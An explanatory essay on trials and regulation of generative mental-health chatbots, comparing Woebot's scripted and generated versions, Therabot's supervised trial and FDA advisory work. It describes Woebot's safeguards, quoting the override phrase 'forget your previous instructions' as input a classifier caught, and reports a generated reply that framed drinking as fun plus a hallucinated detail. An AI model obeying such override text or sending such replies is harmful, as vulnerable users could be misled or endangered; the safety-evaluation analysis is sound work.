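By August 2023, Woebot Health was using language models to interpret users' messages, but it allowed generated replies only in studies that an ethics board oversaw. *AI at Woebot Health* (Gallagher and Srinivasan, 2023) describes how a model sorted each message into a category, and the software then sent text that a person had written for that category. A sorting mistake could still send someone to the wrong exercise.

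### The Woebot trial

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) enrolled 160 American adults in October 2023 for *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*. They randomly assigned 81 to a version of Woebot with generated replies and 79 to a scripted version, for two weeks. Both versions had the same few features, including a conversation about mood, an exercise for challenging negative thoughts and a gratitude journal. The researchers excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent.

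The generated version ran mainly on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that was already ageing. Five safeguards surrounded it:

1. A classifier checked each message for signs that the user meant to harm themselves or someone else, or had recently done so. If it found any, the software kept the message from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines.
2. Another classifier looked for messages that were off topic, such as gibberish or "forget your previous instructions", and the software steered the user back.
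3. The prompt forbade the model to diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's own words. If it could not answer, it was to apologise and ask again.
4. A Microsoft filter checked both the prompt and the reply for harmful content, such as hate or self-harm.
5. Software checked the format of the reply and searched it for banned words before the user saw it.

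Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users, each with a history, a current mood and three negative thoughts, and saw no violations. By the rule of three, up to about 7% of such conversations could still contain one.

Afterwards, two members of the team checked each of the 2,207 generated replies against the four prohibitions in the prompt. Every reply passed, but the reviewers marked four as undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to one user who had typed something in Spanish. The paper counts these as passes in its results but calls them a "guardrail break" in its limitations. The fourth went to a user who had said only that they felt hungover. The model replied that this often comes from drinking too much, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

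That reply could seriously harm someone trying to stop drinking. The model also assumed a pleasant evening that the user had never mentioned. This is a hallucination, although Woebot Health announced that it had seen none. The perfect score means only that the replies followed four rules, none of which covered whether a reply was good for the person reading it. The reviewers and all the authors worked for the company.

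The first safeguard flagged at least one message from about 25% of people in the generated group and 17% in the scripted group. Campellone and colleagues don't report how many of these people were in danger, how many worrying messages the classifier missed, or how often the other safeguards intervened. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the filters prevented bad replies or the model rarely produced any. The researchers suggest a study that removes the safeguards one at a time to find out.

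### What the users noticed

| | Generated replies | Scripted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot after three days, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond at the end | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| User agreed that the chatbot had understood the problem | 98% | 69% |
| Sessions per person | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Exchanges per person | 267 | 342 |
| More comfortable with AI in mental health afterwards | 62% | 66% |

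The trial was too small to show that the two versions were equally satisfying, since the true difference in satisfaction could be about two points in either direction. The difference in understanding is far too large to be chance. After a user described a problem, the chatbot summarised it and asked whether the summary was right, and the researchers measured understanding by how often the user agreed. The scripted version misunderstood its users almost a third of the time, yet they were about as satisfied as users of the other version. They may have liked being asked, even when the summary was wrong.

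About two-thirds of the people in each group guessed that their replies were generated, so the guesses did not distinguish the two versions. This guess was correct for the generated group, where 66% identified their version, but only 34% of the scripted group identified theirs. Part of the reason may be that the generated version was still mostly scripted. Its 2,207 generated replies average about 27 per person, compared with 267 exchanges, so only about one exchange in ten seems to have contained generated text.

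In its preview of the results, the company also reported that symptoms fell in both groups, with no difference between them, and acknowledged that the trial was too small to detect one.

### What two weeks can show about rare harm

Campellone and colleagues recorded no serious adverse events, and no adverse events of any kind that they attributed to the chatbot. But only 81 people used generated replies, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 3.7% of users over two weeks, or 3,700 in every 100,000. It is probably much lower, but the trial cannot establish that, and it did not include the people most likely to come to harm. Two weeks is also too short to reveal a slow decline or a growing dependence on the chatbot.

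A larger trial that merely counted crises would not settle the matter either. Some depressed people will have a crisis whatever app they use, so a researcher needs a comparison group to learn whether the chatbot causes any. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of serious events in the two groups. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If a serious event happens to 1 person in 1,000 with scripted replies and 2 in 1,000 with generated ones, n is about 23,500 per group. Developers are unlikely to run a trial that large before release. A trial of 160 people can find common faults, and reading every reply, as the Woebot team did, finds many more faults than waiting for someone to be hurt.

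### Therabot

Therabot, from researchers at Dartmouth College, generates its own replies. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) summarises their trial, which they published in NEJM AI. They enrolled 210 adults who reported significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. They gave Therabot to 106 and put the other 104 on a waiting list for eight weeks. The app prompted its users daily for the first four weeks, and they could use it as they liked for the next four.

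After four weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire (range 0 to 27) had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot, and the gains lasted to the eighth week.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports a 51% average reduction in depression, which includes improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. Depression scores in the waiting-list group fell 43% as much as in the Therabot group, so the benefit attributable to Therabot at four weeks is about 3.5 points. This is still a substantial effect. Participants used Therabot for an average of about six hours and 260 messages.

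Therabot had gone through several versions by then. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, described its history to an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), models trained on support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then had experts write the training conversations. In tests of an earlier version, more than 90% of replies followed good therapeutic practice, and Jacobson says this gave the team the confidence to start the trial. A 90% rate would be alarming for an unsupervised app, because someone who received 260 replies could get 26 poor ones.

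But staff supervised Therabot by reading all messages in near real time, much as with AMIE, except that nobody sat in on the chat. A research brief by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as thoughts of suicide, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

About 95% of the 106 people used Therabot, and they sent roughly 26,000 messages in total. The 13 corrections amount to one for every 2,000 messages, but one for every eight people. At one failure per 2,000 messages, Woebot's 2,207 generated replies would have contained about one failure, with a one-in-three chance of none. The two teams applied different rules, but Woebot's lack of failures is no reason to think its replies were safer than Therabot's.

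The benefits in the trial came from using Therabot with staff support. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that no generative system was ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

### The choice of comparison group

A trial with a waiting list shows whether people do better with the chatbot than they would have by waiting. The comparison matters because people tend to join a trial when they feel worst and often improve afterwards, as those on the waiting list did. But they knew they were getting nothing, while the Therabot group had daily prompts, a new thing to try and staff who might contact them. Any of these could lift someone's mood, and the trial cannot separate their effects from the effect of the generated replies.

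When a trial compares a generative chatbot with a scripted one, both groups get prompts, attention and therapeutic exercises, and only the text differs. The trial can show whether generated replies add anything, but not whether either version works, because both groups might have improved as much with no app. An earlier trial provides some evidence that a scripted version works. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, students who used the original scripted Woebot for two weeks had a greater reduction in depression, but not in anxiety, than students who only received information.

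The comparison also determines how large a trial has to be. Suppose that depression scores fall by 2.6 points on a waiting list, 5.0 with a scripted chatbot and 6.1 with a generated one, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 6. For an average score, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6² / d²

where d is the difference to be detected. Against the waiting list d is 3.5, and 46 people per group are enough. Against the scripted chatbot d is 1.1, and the trial needs about 470. The middle figure of 5.0 is invented, but any scripted chatbot that helps at all makes the fair comparison much more expensive than the flattering one.

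A third comparison could be with what people already use. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to a group that only filled in questionnaires. With about 60 people per group, their pilot could detect only large differences, but the design is useful because people without a therapist can already turn to ChatGPT.

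### Woebot closes

Woebot Health shut its app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). She also argued that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it (STAT, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025). Neither reason concerns the quality of the chatbot's replies, though a founder's account of a failed business deserves some caution. The company had itself called for regulation in 2023, arguing that users could not tell tested apps from untested ones.

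Lazzaro (2025) reports in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* that Joe Braidwood closed another app, Yara AI, for a different reason. He had decided that AI therapy was too dangerous.

Other makers avoid the FDA's requirements by not claiming to treat anything. Under guidance the agency revised in January 2026, a low-risk app can claim to help with stress and still qualify for lighter oversight, but not if it claims to help treat an anxiety disorder, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app maker. Two chatbots could therefore send identical replies and face different demands for evidence.

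At the FDA's meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI defended this arrangement for the company's app, Ash. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research centre, objected that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Hull is also the first author of *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression and Anxiety* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which followed 305 adults while they used a chatbot. The title is too strong, because a study without a randomised comparison cannot show that the chatbot reduced users' depression. In the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list improved by 2.63 points without a chatbot.

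### What the FDA's advisers asked for

The FDA put a hypothetical case to its committee on 6 November 2025. A doctor prescribes a chatbot built on a language model to an adult with major depression who refuses to see a therapist. The committee wanted:

- a stronger comparison than a waiting list
- few exclusions, so that participants resemble real patients
- measures of how well people function, as well as the usual depression score
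- the rate at which the device misses safety events
- testing in steps, beginning with a clinician overseeing the device
- monitoring after release for changes in performance, overuse and harm.

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that waiting lists "may not be ideal" as control groups, along with a wish for long trials by independent investigators. Therabot's trial had clinical oversight, but its control group was a waiting list. Woebot's trial had a better comparison, but it excluded people at high risk of suicide, and its paper gives no rate of missed safety events.

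The committee was stricter about chatbots that act more independently. Members would consider allowing sales without a prescription only for people with mild depression, and only if the evidence was as strong as for supervised use. They saw much greater danger in a chatbot that diagnoses people itself, because it would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts. They also wanted separate large trials in children and adolescents, but they did not set a pass mark, such as the highest acceptable share of missed crises.

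Jacobson warned the committee against expecting perfection and suggested human performance as the benchmark, as with self-driving cars. This is a reasonable standard, but applying it would require measuring how often therapists miss a crisis, which neither trial did.

### Regulation in 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices of every kind. In the paper, the FDA proposes to judge risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington points out that the FDA doesn't state in the paper how much evidence each level of risk would require.

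The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for thorough monitoring afterwards. There is a good argument for this, since no affordable trial can measure rare harm. But it depends on the monitoring detecting harm, and the chat log won't show a crisis that happens after the person closes the app.

Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that hundreds of comments arrived. The paper is not guidance, and Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. At the end of September 2026, Moen counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices, none for a generative mental health product.

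A pilot programme called TEMPO lets selected digital health products reach patients before the FDA has authorised them, and in September 2026 it admitted generative products from Limbic and Cadence (康, 2026, *美國FDA推試點計畫 加速生成式AI醫療設備上市*). The programme covers depression and anxiety, among other conditions, and Moen notes that patients must use the products alongside clinician-supervised treatment. This requirement fits the committee's advice to begin with oversight, but it does little for people who have no clinician.

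### Scripted replies, generated replies or no help

The strongest argument for generated replies is that many people get no treatment. Jacobson estimates that there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. KQED reports that only 43% of adults with a mental health condition receive treatment, and that about 55% of counties have no psychiatrist, psychologist or social worker. If Therabot's effect is real, waiting for proof of safety also deprives people of, on average, a few points of relief from depression.

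Scripted chatbots, like generative ones, can answer at any hour, and clinicians can read everything a scripted chatbot might send. In the Woebot trial, users of the scripted version were about as satisfied as users of the generative version, and they mostly believed its replies were generated. The case for generated replies therefore depends on what they add to scripted ones, and so far there is little evidence that they add anything. Jacobson argues that digital tools often fail because people stop using them. Therabot's users kept using it, but in the Woebot trial, people who received generated replies had slightly fewer sessions than those who received scripted ones.

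Generated replies came with much better understanding of the user's problem, but this improvement may owe more to how the model interprets messages than to its writing the replies. The company found that one of its language-model components was about twice as accurate as its usual classifier at identifying what was troubling someone. A model that reads the message and then picks a scripted reply might keep most of that gain without the risk of sending an unapproved sentence. Gallagher and Srinivasan had described this design two months before the trial began, but the trial did not include a third group to test it.

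The other way to limit the risk is supervision, which is hard to extend to many people. If Therabot had 10,000 users who behaved like those in the trial, staff would have to read about 2.5 million messages in eight weeks and step in about 2,600 times, or 47 times a day. Software could pick out the messages that need a person, but then nobody would read the ones it missed. A developer who wants to offer generated therapy without staff reading every message should first publish how often that software misses a crisis. Until then, scripted replies are the better choice for people using a chatbot unsupervised.
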